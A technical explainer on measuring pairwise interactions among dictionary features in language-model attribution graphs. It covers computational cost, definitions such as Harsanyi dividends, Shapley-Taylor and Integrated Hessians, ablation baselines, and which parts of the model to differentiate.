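# Measuring pairwise interactions among thousands of active dictionary features in attribution graphs

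## Attribution graphs and the cost of adding pairs

An attribution graph maps how a language model arrives at its output on one prompt. Its nodes are small, mostly interpretable pieces of the model's internal activity, and its edges are numbers that measure how strongly one piece drives another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the current form of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method gives each piece its own effect. Two pieces can also have a joint effect that appears only when both are present, or that disappears only when both are gone. Measuring joint effects takes far more computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pieces.

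### Dictionary features and transcoders

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words). For each token it keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which it updates layer by layer. Attention heads copy information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. Individual MLP neurons are hard to study because a typical neuron fires for several unrelated concepts. This probably happens because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

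Sparse dictionaries are the usual way around this. A sparse dictionary is an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of a model, leaving the model itself unchanged. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for building attribution graphs, write it in two lines. The dictionary takes a vector $h$ from the model and computes

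$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad h' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one dictionary feature. The function $f$ keeps activations from going negative, and training pushes most of them to exactly zero on any given token. There are many more features than numbers in $h$, often at least 32 times as many, which lets each feature specialise. An active feature is one with a non-zero activation at a given layer and token position, so a feature active at two positions counts twice. People mostly work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

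Dictionaries differ in what $h'$ has to match. In a sparse autoencoder it has to match $h$ itself, so the features describe what the model represents at one point. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features approximate a step of computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders to trace how the small model GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues prefer this kind, partly because its causal chains from input to output are shorter, averaging 2.3 steps against 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

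The reconstruction is never perfect. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and still leaves a normalised error of 21.7%.

### Building the graph

To build the graph, the software first runs the unmodified model on the prompt to find which features are active. It then replaces every MLP with its transcoder and adds back the transcoder's error, so that the outputs on this prompt match the original exactly. It also holds attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the first run. In the resulting local replacement model, a feature's pre-activation (its value before $f$) is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

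The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the leftover transcoder errors, and the output logits, which are the model's raw scores for candidate next tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the amount by which the target's pre-activation rises per unit of $a_s$, along every route that does not pass through another feature. An edge of weight 2 therefore means that the source supplies 2 units of the target's input on this prompt. One backward pass from a target (the procedure that computes derivatives in a neural network) gives all the edges into that target, and the software repeats it for each target. This is quick. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether the Qwen-3 models plan ahead, reports times from a few seconds for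 the 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for the 14-billion one.

In a typical result from Hanna and colleagues, the graph for Gemma-2 (2B), prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, includes features for Texas between the Dallas token and the answer, Austin. To check this, they set the Texas features to minus four times their normal activation and turned up features for California. Sacramento then became the most likely completion, with a probability of 0.30. Because they changed both groups of features in a single run, the switch to Sacramento is a joint effect, and that run alone is not enough to divide it between the two groups.

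An edge in an attribution graph is the effect of one feature on another. A pair interaction concerns the joint effect of two features on some third quantity, so the graph's edges don't include it.

### Scoring features one at a time

The direct way to learn what a feature does is to ablate it, which means setting its activation to zero, and rerun the model to see how a metric changes. The metric is a single number, such as the difference between two logits. Each run is described by a mask $m$, a list with one entry per active feature, 1 if the feature is kept and 0 if it is ablated. The metric under that mask is $F(m)$.

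Activation patching is similar, but it sets the feature to its value from a run on a different prompt instead of to zero. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the right answer is "Mary", and a corrupted copy in which Mary gives the bag away and the right answer is "John". The experimenter runs the corrupted copy, replaces one activation with its value from the original run, and measures how far the metric moves back towards "Mary".

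Either way, every feature tested costs a forward pass, which is one complete run of the model. First-order attribution gets an estimate for all of them with calculus. In the form that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use, the effect of changing an activation is roughly the gradient of the metric multiplied by the size of the change. For ablation the activation falls from $a_i$ to zero, so

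$$\text{effect of ablating feature } i \;\approx\; -\,a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}.$$

One backward pass is enough for every feature because the metric is a single number. Backpropagation starts from that number and applies the chain rule backward through the layers, reusing the derivatives from the layer above at each step. By the time it reaches the input, it has computed the metric's derivative with respect to every feature in the model. Each feature then needs only one multiplication. Nanda estimates the saving at about 30,000-fold for scoring every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

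A known weakness of the estimate is that it uses a derivative, which describes the effect of a tiny change, to predict the effect of an ablation, which is a larger change. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most sparse autoencoder features in the small model Pythia-70M but too low in the earliest layers, so their experiments used a more accurate version that takes more compute because it sums gradients at ten points between the two values. Nanda reports that the estimate works decently for small pieces, such as the output of one head, but badly for a whole residual stream. For attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another, summed over all paths, with the effect of actually ablating the upstream feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good enough for finding features worth a closer look.

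All of these errors concern the size of single effects. The pairs would still be missing even if those sizes were exact.

### What a list of single effects leaves out

For example, when Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36+59, they found features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, and that push the model towards answers ending in 5. In a simplified version, the metric gains one point if an "ends in 6" feature and an "ends in 9" feature are both active, and nothing otherwise. Ablating either feature loses the point. Ablating both also loses only one point, because the two features together contributed only one.

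By contrast, two unrelated features each add one point, while two redundant features add one point in total, whether one or both are active.

| Mechanism | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Independent | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The two middle columns alone don't distinguish "both needed" from "independent". The "either is enough" case is worse, because both features score zero and a researcher would reasonably discard them. Only joint ablation, which removes both features in the same forward pass, separates the three rows. The "both needed" row shows synergy, where two features do more together than separately, and the "either is enough" row shows redundancy, where their effects overlap.

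The real model behaves much like the "both needed" row. Suppressing the final-digit feature on either number shut down the whole pathway for the last digit of the answer. With the feature for 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, and with the feature for 9 suppressed, it answered 91. In the attribution graph, though, each digit feature has one edge into the lookup feature, and the edges add up. Both features are needed because the activation function lets the lookup feature fire only if the summed input is large enough, and neither edge weight represents that requirement.

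*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) gives the general argument. An interaction between two edges that feed the same input can appear only in the second-order and higher terms of a Taylor expansion, so a first-order score misses it. Averaging gradients along a path can capture some of the curvature, but it divides that curvature among individual edges, so the result doesn't show which pair interacted.

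There is some evidence that this matters outside toy examples. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measures all 45 pairs in the circuit of ten attention heads that GPT-2 uses to handle sentences like the one about John and Mary. First-order patching barely detects three of the heads, yet they contribute substantially in pairs. The strongest synergy is between the induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, and the heads that suppress the repeated name. It measures 0.383, compared with a redundancy of 0.003. This shows that single effects can miss important parts of a real model. However, these are ten heads in one very well-studied circuit, and an attention head is a much bigger unit than a dictionary feature. How often single effects miss something important among thousands of features is unknown.

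### The bill

Measuring every pair is trivial with ten heads but not with dictionary features, even though sparsity greatly reduces the number of pairs. A public cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2 (2B), one of those used in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), has 426,000 features. These form about 91 billion pairs, but only pairs of active features count. The largest dictionaries of Ameisen and colleagues average 88 active features per token on an 18-layer research model and 235 on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations also gives the range of interest as hundreds per token or fewer.

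Those figures are per token, and the total grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. At 235 per token, a prompt of 13 tokens has about 3,000 active features. That is modest compared with the published numbers for whole prompts, which are mostly limits that researchers set to save memory. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses a limit of 7,500 feature nodes, and *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether a model's code is correct, uses a limit of 8,192.

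A set of 3,000 active features contains 3,000 × 2,999 / 2 = 4,498,500 pairs and about 4.5 billion triples. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the hardware runs 100 forward passes a second.

| What to measure | Forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every single ablation | 3,000 | 30 seconds |
| Every pair | 4,498,500 | 12.5 hours |
| Every triple | about 4.5 billion | about 520 days |

First-order attribution, by contrast, needs one forward and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, which puts the total at 0.03 seconds.

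The 12.5 hours covers only one prompt. The planning study traced up to 100 rhyming couplets per model, and at this rate, all pairs for 100 prompts would take 52 days. At the study's ceiling of 7,500 features, a single prompt has 28 million pairs and needs more than three days. Hardware ten times faster would let the same 12.5 hours cover only about three times as many features.

Most of those 4.5 million interactions are presumably close to zero and could be left out, but single effects don't reliably identify which ones, as the backup case shows. Measuring all 4,950 pairs among 100 features takes under a minute, so a shortcut can be tested against the full answer, at least for small sets.

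Adding pair terms to an attribution graph takes several steps. Researchers first define the interaction between two features, then choose which computation to differentiate. Hessian-vector products extract second-derivative information without writing out the whole table of pairs, so they can estimate interactions with little compute and help select candidate pairs for closer measurement. Random joint ablations provide a further estimate. Researchers then prune the graph to the features and pairs worth keeping, and check the result with exhaustive joint ablation on a small set.

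## Defining the interaction between two features

The pair interaction is the part of a joint ablation's effect that the two separate effects don't account for. Let $F(1,1)$ be the metric with features $i$ and $j$ both on, $F(0,1)$ the metric with only $i$ ablated, $F(1,0)$ the metric with only $j$ ablated, and $F(0,0)$ the metric with both ablated. Every other active feature stays on in all four runs. The interaction is

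$$I_{ij} = F(1,1) - F(0,1) - F(1,0) + F(0,0).$$

The joint ablation changes the metric by $F(0,0)-F(1,1)$. Subtracting the two single effects, $F(0,1)-F(1,1)$ and $F(1,0)-F(1,1)$, leaves exactly these four terms. Another grouping of the same terms is

$$I_{ij} = [F(1,1)-F(0,1)] - [F(1,0)-F(0,0)],$$

which is what feature $i$ adds to the metric when $j$ is on, minus what $i$ adds when $j$ is off. So two features interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is there. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, treat this quantity as the discrete version of a second derivative.

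Measuring one pair takes four runs, but most of them can be reused for other pairs. $F(1,1)$ is the same run for every pair, and the run that ablates only feature $i$ can be reused for every pair that includes $i$. Once the single-feature ablations are done, each pair needs only one new run, with both features off.

### Simple cases by hand

If both features are needed, as in the addition example, then $F = m_1 m_2$, the logical AND of the two mask entries, and the interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$. If either feature alone is enough, then $F = m_1 + m_2 - m_1 m_2$, the logical OR, and the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. If the features act independently, then $F = m_1 + m_2$ and the interaction is $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$.

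What the sign of an interaction means depends on the signs of the single effects. A positive interaction indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy only when the features push the metric up. If two features are both needed to push the metric down, so that $F = -m_1 m_2$, they are synergistic, but their interaction is −1. Dhamdhere and colleagues found the reverse in a model that predicts house prices. For houses with a predicted price below the average, the single effects were negative and the pair interactions positive, which meant that the features were substitutes.

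A negative interaction can also come from cancellation. In the exclusive-or function, $F = m_1 + m_2 - 2m_1m_2$, either feature alone gives 1 and both together give 0, so the interaction is $0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$.

### From the interaction to the Hessian

So far each mask entry has been 0 or 1. If an entry can also be a fraction, so that $m_i = 0.5$ runs feature $i$ at half its activation, then the metric becomes a function that calculus applies to. Adding up the derivative along the way from off to on gives the effect of feature $i$, with $j$ on and then with $j$ off:

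$$F(1,1)-F(0,1)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial m_i}(u,1)\,du, \qquad F(1,0)-F(0,0)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial m_i}(u,0)\,du.$$

The interaction is the difference between these two integrals. At each $u$, the gap between the derivative at $m_j = 1$ and the derivative at $m_j = 0$ is itself an integral over $m_j$, so

$$I_{ij} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial m_i\,\partial m_j}(u,v)\,du\,dv.$$

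The unit square has an area of 1, so the interaction is the average of the mixed second derivative over all combinations of the two mask entries. The Hessian at the prompt contains that derivative at a single corner of the square, where both entries are 1. It is a one-point estimate of an average. If the mask scales activations that stay at their values on the prompt, the estimate is

$$I_{ij} \;\approx\; H_{ij} = a_i\,a_j\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial a_i\,\partial a_j},$$

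which is the pair version of multiplying a gradient by an activation.

For AND and OR, the mixed derivative is constant over the square (+1 and −1, respectively), so the Hessian gives the exact interaction. For $F = m_1^2 m_2$, the mixed derivative is $2m_1$, which is 2 at the corner and 1 on average, so the Hessian gives twice the true interaction.

The second derivative at an input can also miss an interaction altogether. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes an exclusive-or network whose output is flat around each of the four possible inputs. The features interact strongly, but all the second derivatives at those inputs are zero because the curvature lies between the inputs. In a network with hard thresholds, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, which is one reason it matters which computation researchers differentiate.

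### Removing a whole set of features

The same second derivatives give an estimate for removing any set $S$ of features at once. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the metric with respect to $m_i$ at the prompt, $\mathbf{1}$ the mask with everything on, and $\mathbf{1}_S$ the vector with a 1 for each feature in $S$ and a 0 elsewhere. A Taylor expansion to second order gives

$$F(\mathbf{1}-\mathbf{1}_S) \;\approx\; F(\mathbf{1}) \;-\; \sum_{i\in S} g_i \;+\; \frac12\sum_{i\in S} H_{ii} \;+\; \sum_{\substack{i,j\in S\\ i<j}} H_{ij}.$$

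The factor of one half disappears from the last sum because the Hessian has two equal entries for each pair, $H_{ij}$ and $H_{ji}$.

The diagonal terms $H_{ii}$ correct the estimated effects of ablating single features. With $F = m_1^2$, for example, the gradient at the prompt is 2, so the first-order estimate is that ablation lowers the metric by 2. The actual drop is 1, and the diagonal term, $\frac12 \times 2 = 1$, accounts for the difference. A researcher who has already ablated each feature separately can replace the gradient and diagonal terms with the measured effects. Only the off-diagonal terms, or measured interactions used in their place, describe the joint effects of features.

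The formula recovers both simple cases. For AND, both gradients are 1 and the off-diagonal term is +1, so removing both features takes the metric from 1 to $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$. For OR, both gradients are 0 when both features are on, so the off-diagonal term of −1 accounts for the entire drop from 1 to 0.

Small pair terms can add up to a large effect. Removing 100 features involves 100 single effects but 4,950 pairs. If each pair term were 1% of a typical single effect, and all had the same sign, the pairs would amount to about half of the total from single effects. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris suggest ablating a group of components together and comparing the effect with the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone, which takes little compute. A difference proves that the group contains interactions, but doesn't show which components are responsible. Agreement is weaker evidence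 that there are none, because positive and negative interactions may have cancelled.

### The state of the other features

Everything above keeps the rest of the features on. The answer can change completely if they are off. Take

$$F = m_1 m_2 (1 - m_3),$$

where features 1 and 2 work together and feature 3 suppresses their output. With feature 3 on, the metric is 0 whatever the other two do, so their interaction is 0. With feature 3 off, the function is a plain AND and the interaction is 1.

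With all three features on, ablating feature 1 or feature 2 alone doesn't change the metric, and the two have no interaction. Ablating feature 3 raises the metric by 1, and feature 3 has an interaction of −1 with each of the others, so the single effects and pair interactions do give some evidence of the mechanism. But their sum predicts that removing all three features changes the metric by $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, and the true change is 0. The missing +1 is a three-way interaction, which no set of pair terms at the prompt can represent.

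The background can reverse the interaction's sign. Suppose the metric is 1 if at least two of three features are on, and 0 otherwise. When the third feature is on, either of the other two is enough, so they are redundant and their interaction is −1. When the third feature is off, both are necessary and their interaction is +1.

Real models have components that behave like this. MacLeod and colleagues note that GPT-2's circuit for the sentences about John and Mary includes backup heads, which seem to copy the name only when the primary heads aren't doing so. While the primary heads are on, ablating two backup heads together could easily have no effect.

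When 3,000 features are active, any pair has $2^{2998}$ possible backgrounds, where a background is one on/off setting of the other 2,998 features. That is too many to report an interaction for each, so a definition must either pick one background or average over many.

### Averages over backgrounds

Existing interaction measures differ mainly in how they weight backgrounds. They are easy to compare with a construction used by Dhamdhere and colleagues, which turns on each of the other features independently with probability $p$ and takes the expected interaction. At $p = 1$ all the other features are on, which gives the pair interaction at the prompt. Other measures correspond to other values of $p$ or to averages over $p$.

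#### Harsanyi dividends

At $p = 0$ every other feature is off, and the result is the pair's Harsanyi dividend, from cooperative game theory. It measures what two features add together when nothing else is present. There is a dividend for every set of features, not only for pairs:

$$D(S) = \sum_{L\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,F(L),$$

where $F(L)$ is the metric with only the features in $L$ on. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes the dividend as the extra benefit from a set beyond what its members provide alone or in smaller groups.

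The main advantage of Harsanyi dividends is that they reconstruct the metric exactly. For any mask, the metric equals the sum of the dividends of every set whose features are all on. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) relies on this property to explain a language model's output in terms of combinations of input phrases. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) credits Harsanyi with a 1963 proof that the dividends add up to the full output.

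In the suppression example, the only non-zero dividends are +1 for the pair of features 1 and 2 and −1 for the set of all three. The pair interaction at the prompt is the sum of the dividends of every set that contains both features, here $1 - 1 = 0$, so it combines the pair's own dividend with those of larger sets. The pair's dividend separates out its own contribution, but it is measured with thousands of other features that were active on the prompt turned off, a state that may have little to do with how the model normally works.

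#### Fourier coefficients

At $p = 1/2$ every background is equally likely. This average is closely related to the Fourier transform over masks, which Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use to study interactions among words, training examples and attention heads. The coefficient for a set $T$ is

$$\hat F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(S),$$

where $S$ runs over all $2^n$ sets of features that could be on. For a pair, the sign is positive if both features are on or both are off, and negative if exactly one is on. Each of the $2^{n-2}$ backgrounds therefore contributes its four runs with the same signs as in the pair interaction, and

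$$\hat F(\{i,j\}) = \frac{2^{n-2}}{2^n}\times\text{average interaction} = \frac14\times\text{average interaction}.$$

The average itself is known as the Banzhaf interaction index. (The conversion table in the appendix of *ProxySPEX* has a factor of −2 for sets of every size. That is right only for single features, and for pairs the factor is +4.)

Fourier coefficients are useful for predicting the metric under random masks. The transform is orthogonal, so the squared coefficient of a pair is the part of the metric's variance across masks that belongs to that pair alone. This makes the coefficients natural targets for algorithms that learn from random joint ablations. However, with 3,000 features, almost every random mask leaves between 1,400 and 1,600 of them on. Each coefficient is an average over these masks, so it describes a model with about half of its active features missing and gives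 practically no weight to the intact model.

#### The Shapley indices

The Shapley interaction index weights all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 equally instead of fixing $p$. In the example where any two of three features are enough, each pair's interaction is +1 in one background and −1 in the other, so it averages to 0 even though the function consists entirely of joint effects. The Fourier average is also 0, for the same reason.

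Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the values of the Shapley interaction index also don't sum to the total effect. For a function with a three-way term, $c\,m_1m_2m_3$, the index gives each of the three pairs $c/2$, for a total of $1.5c$, although the term contributes only $c$. *Faith-Shap* (2022) confirms that neither this index nor the Banzhaf index satisfies efficiency, the requirement that all the terms sum to the metric with everything on minus the metric with everything off.

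Their replacement, the Shapley-Taylor index, satisfies it. The calculation puts the features in a random order and measures each pair's interaction with only the features that come before both of them switched on. The index is the average over all orders, which works out as

$$ST_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1} I_{ij}(T),$$

where $T$ is the set of other features that are on and $I_{ij}(T)$ is the interaction against that background. In terms of $p$, the weight is $2(1-p)$, which favours backgrounds with few features on. Each pair now gets $c/3$ of the three-way term, and the total is $c$.

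The Shapley-Taylor index suits a researcher who wants to divide the whole output among single features and pairs. Its single-feature terms measure what each feature adds when all the others are off, whereas ablation measures the effect of removing a feature from the intact model. For an AND of two features, both single-feature terms are 0 and the pair term is 1, but both ablation effects are −1. Combining Shapley-Taylor pair terms with ablation effects would therefore count some of the output twice.

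#### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues approach the problem through derivatives. They start from Integrated Gradients, a method that gives a feature its average gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input, multiplied by the change in the feature. That score is itself a function of the input, so they apply the method again to find how much feature $j$ contributes to the score of feature $i$. With a baseline of everything off, the result for two different features is

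$$\Gamma_{ij} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\;\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial m_i\,\partial m_j}\big(\alpha\beta\,\mathbf{1}\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

At each point, this integral scales all the features to the same fraction $\alpha\beta$ of their activation, whereas the unit-square integral changes two features and leaves the others at full activation.

The entries of $\Gamma$ sum to the metric with all features on minus the metric with all features off, and each row sums to that feature's Integrated Gradients score. This makes the results easy to add to an existing list of scores, but part of an interaction can be counted as main effects. For AND, $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$ are 1/4 each, and the diagonal entries, which Janizek and colleagues interpret as main effects, make up the other half, even though neither feature has any effect alone.

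A non-zero off-diagonal entry is still a reliable sign that two features interact. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, show that these entries are all zero if the features contribute separately. They also fitted a model to 500 noisy samples of a known function of eight variables, and the second-order scores matched the interactions in that function.

An experiment by Janizek and colleagues gives some support for averaging along a path. They trained a small network on a sum of 20 pair interactions among ten inputs, ranked the interactions by several methods, and removed them in order before retraining. In the case they show in detail, the path average identified the important interactions sooner than the Hessian at the input, although a sampled Shapley interaction index, which is much slower, did at least as well. Ten independent inputs are very different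 from thousands of features inside a language model, so the result supports averaging in general more than this particular path.

#### The same functions under each measure

The table gives the interaction between features 1 and 2 for three functions. The Integrated Hessians values are the sum $\Gamma_{12} + \Gamma_{21}$, with the last function written as $m_1m_2 + m_1m_3 + m_2m_3 - 2m_1m_2m_3$.

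| Measure | Other features | AND | Suppressed by feature 3 | Any two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction at the prompt | All on | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Harsanyi dividend | All off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourier coefficient × 4 | Each on half the time | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | Every $p$ equally | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | Every $p$, mostly low | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Integrated Hessians | All scaled together | 1/2 | 5/18 | 1/18 |

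The interaction at the prompt is the closest match for an attribution graph, because both describe the model with all of its active features present. It predicts what happens when a researcher removes two features from the model as it ran. Its weakness is that it misses a real mechanism when something else is suppressing it, which is why the suppression column shows 0. A few extra measurements with likely suppressors turned off would reveal the mechanism without averaging over every possible background.

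### What "off" means

The numbers so far also depend on the value that replaces an ablated feature, and all of them come from zero ablation. Mean ablation instead uses the feature's average over some set of texts, and resample ablation is activation patching with values from other texts, usually averaged over many draws. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the definition of an absent feature is often the most consequential choice in methods based on Shapley values. Within a single paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues set a missing word's embedding to zero in their model of film reviews but replaced a missing feature with its average over the training data in their house-price model.

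For example, suppose two features each have an activation of 3 on the prompt, and the metric is 1 if their sum is at least 5. On other texts, each feature is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, so its mean is 2.

| Replacement value | Both on | One ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Values from two separate texts | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
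| Values from the same text | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The model is the same in every row. The features are synergistic under zero ablation but look redundant under mean ablation, because a mean of 2 is enough to keep the sum at 5 when the other feature is intact. The last row assumes the two features always fire together on other texts.

These differences should usually be smaller for dictionary features than in this example. If a feature is active on one token in a hundred, with an average activation of 4 on those tokens, its overall mean is 0.04, so replacing it with its mean is nearly the same as setting it to zero. Most random draws would be exactly zero. The differences could be large again if the draws come from texts that closely resemble the prompt, such as Nanda's corrupted copies, because many of the same features would be active.

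Whether the replacement values should come from the same text is a question that *Generalized Wick Decompositions* treats in detail. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, define two quantities. The generalised covariance comes from a decomposition based on cumulants, which are statistics that extend the covariance to more than two variables. For a metric $f(x,y)$ of two features it is

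$$K = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same text}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{separate texts}}[f],$$

which measures how much it matters, on average over many texts, that the two features occur together as they do. It doesn't involve the prompt at all. In the example it is $1/2 - 1/4 = 1/4$.

The generalised Wick product applies to a particular prompt. It takes the interaction under draws from separate texts and subtracts the generalised covariance:

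$$W = \big(f(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{Y}[f(x,Y)] - \mathbb{E}_{X}[f(X,y)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{separate texts}}[f]\big) - K.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the values on the prompt, and $X$ and $Y$ are the replacements. In the example, $W = 1/4 - 1/4 = 0$. The features interact on this prompt, but no more than expected given that they tend to fire together. The Wick product is therefore useful for finding unusual interactions. MacLeod and colleagues propose using it to check whether a model that behaved safely on supervised data is doing something new on other data. It is less useful for explaining an ordinary prompt, because it can be zero for a mechanism that the model uses all the time.

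Another option is to choose replacement values that are plausible given the features that stay on. This avoids combinations that never occur in the model, but it lets correlations between features affect the scores. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) finds that the Shapley-Taylor index then violates the functional null axiom, which says that a feature with no effect on the function's output should get no credit. This is a serious drawback for a graph meant to show which features cause the output.

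Zero ablation has a clear meaning for dictionary features, since zero is the value they take on most tokens. It is also the simplest to relate to the Hessian, because the path from on to off moves a feature's mask entry from 1 to 0. The same integral works for other replacements, but each activation has to move from its value on the prompt to the replacement value, and resampling needs a separate integral for every draw.

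## Choosing which computation to differentiate

The same prompt and the same features give a different function $F$ depending on which parts of the model respond when a feature goes missing. In the local replacement model, where attention patterns and normalisation denominators keep their values from the prompt, a target's pre-activation is a plain sum over its sources. With a mask on the sources it is

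$$h_t(m) = c_t + \sum_s m_s\,a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $c_t$ collects the biases, transcoder errors and input tokens. No term contains two mask entries, so every mixed derivative is exactly zero, and so is every pair interaction. A researcher could run all 4.5 million joint ablations on this sum and would get 4.5 million zeros.

Ameisen and colleagues chose this design because linearity makes attribution well defined. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply the method to image generators and point out that the entire replacement model is a weighted sum plus a constant if the set of active features also stays fixed.

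Attribution graphs decompose a feature's pre-activation instead of its activation, since the pre-activation is additive and stays informative when the feature is off. This is sensible for edges, but it omits an interaction worth measuring. In the addition example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lookup feature fires only when both digit features are active, so the digit features interact on its activation but not on its pre-activation.

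### When one feature feeds the other

The zeros also depend on how the mask treats a feature downstream of another. If feature $i$ feeds feature $j$, ablating $i$ would normally change $j$. A mask can clamp $j$ at $m_j a_j$, with $a_j$ taken from the prompt, or recompute it as $m_j f(h_j)$, with $h_j$ taken from the current run.

Suppose $j$ receives 2 units of input from $i$ and 1 unit from elsewhere, and the metric is $j$'s activation.

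| Rule for $j$ | Both on | $i$ ablated | $j$ ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Clamped | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction of 2 is real, but the attribution graph already contains it as the weight of the edge from $i$ to $j$. Feature $i$ acts on the metric through $j$, so it has no effect once $j$ is removed. With recomputation, every pair of features along a chain interacts in this way, even if the chain only adds.

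Clamping $j$ removes the effect that $i$ has through $j$, but clamping every feature removes far more. For example, the two digit features interact on the answer because the lookup feature combines their contributions, so clamping the lookup feature removes that interaction. For pair terms that add something to the graph, the best rule is probably to clamp only the downstream member of the pair and recompute everything else. Each such pair needs two new runs instead of one, because a run that ablates $i$ with $j$ clamped can be used only for that pair, while a run that ablates $i$ with everything recomputed can be used for every pair containing $i$.

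Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching, which computes the altered MLP outputs once and holds them fixed over a chosen range of layers. This blocks knock-on effects within the range, so a joint ablation misses any interaction that arises at a feature there. Their alternative, iterative patching, includes these effects by recomputing the features layer by layer, but errors can cascade because it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

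### What to release

A researcher who wants pair terms has to let some part of the model respond again. There are four candidates.

| Part released | Interactions it restores | Hessian at the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (all sources clamped) | None | Exactly 0 |
| Activation thresholds | Features that jointly switch another feature on or off | 0, except at a threshold |
| Attention patterns | Features that jointly determine which token a head attends to | Usually non-zero |
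| Normalisation denominators | Almost any two features, through a shared scale | Usually non-zero |
| Original MLPs | Features that feed the same neurons | Non-zero if the neurons are smooth |

The local replacement model keeps the thresholds, but the edges measure only effects along paths that don't pass through them. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for GPT-2 in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. Each edge in their graphs is linear, but an effect that passes through an intermediate feature may be nonlinear, because that feature can switch off.

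Normalisation denominators are the least attractive quantities to unfreeze. Before each attention layer and MLP, the model divides the residual stream by something close to its length. Suppose the stream has three perpendicular parts: feature 1 with length 3, feature 2 with length 12, and everything else with length 4. The metric is the length of feature 1's part after the division. With both features on, the total length is 13 and the metric is 3/13, or 0.23. Without feature 2, the total length is 5 and the metric is 0.60. Without feature 1, the metric is 0 whether or not feature 2 is on. The interaction is therefore $0.23 - 0 - 0.60 + 0 = -0.37$, although feature 2 contributes nothing in the direction that the metric measures. The Hessian at the prompt gives −0.17, which has the right sign but is less than half the size. Any large feature interacts with many others in this way, so such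 pairs could easily fill a ranking.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of the normalisation in its model, describing it as non-linear but not very expressive. Ameisen and colleagues, however, suspect that the fixed denominators are why the local replacement model gets the size of perturbation effects so wrong. It seems reasonable to hold the denominators fixed when looking for mechanisms and let them vary when predicting how much an ablation will change the output.

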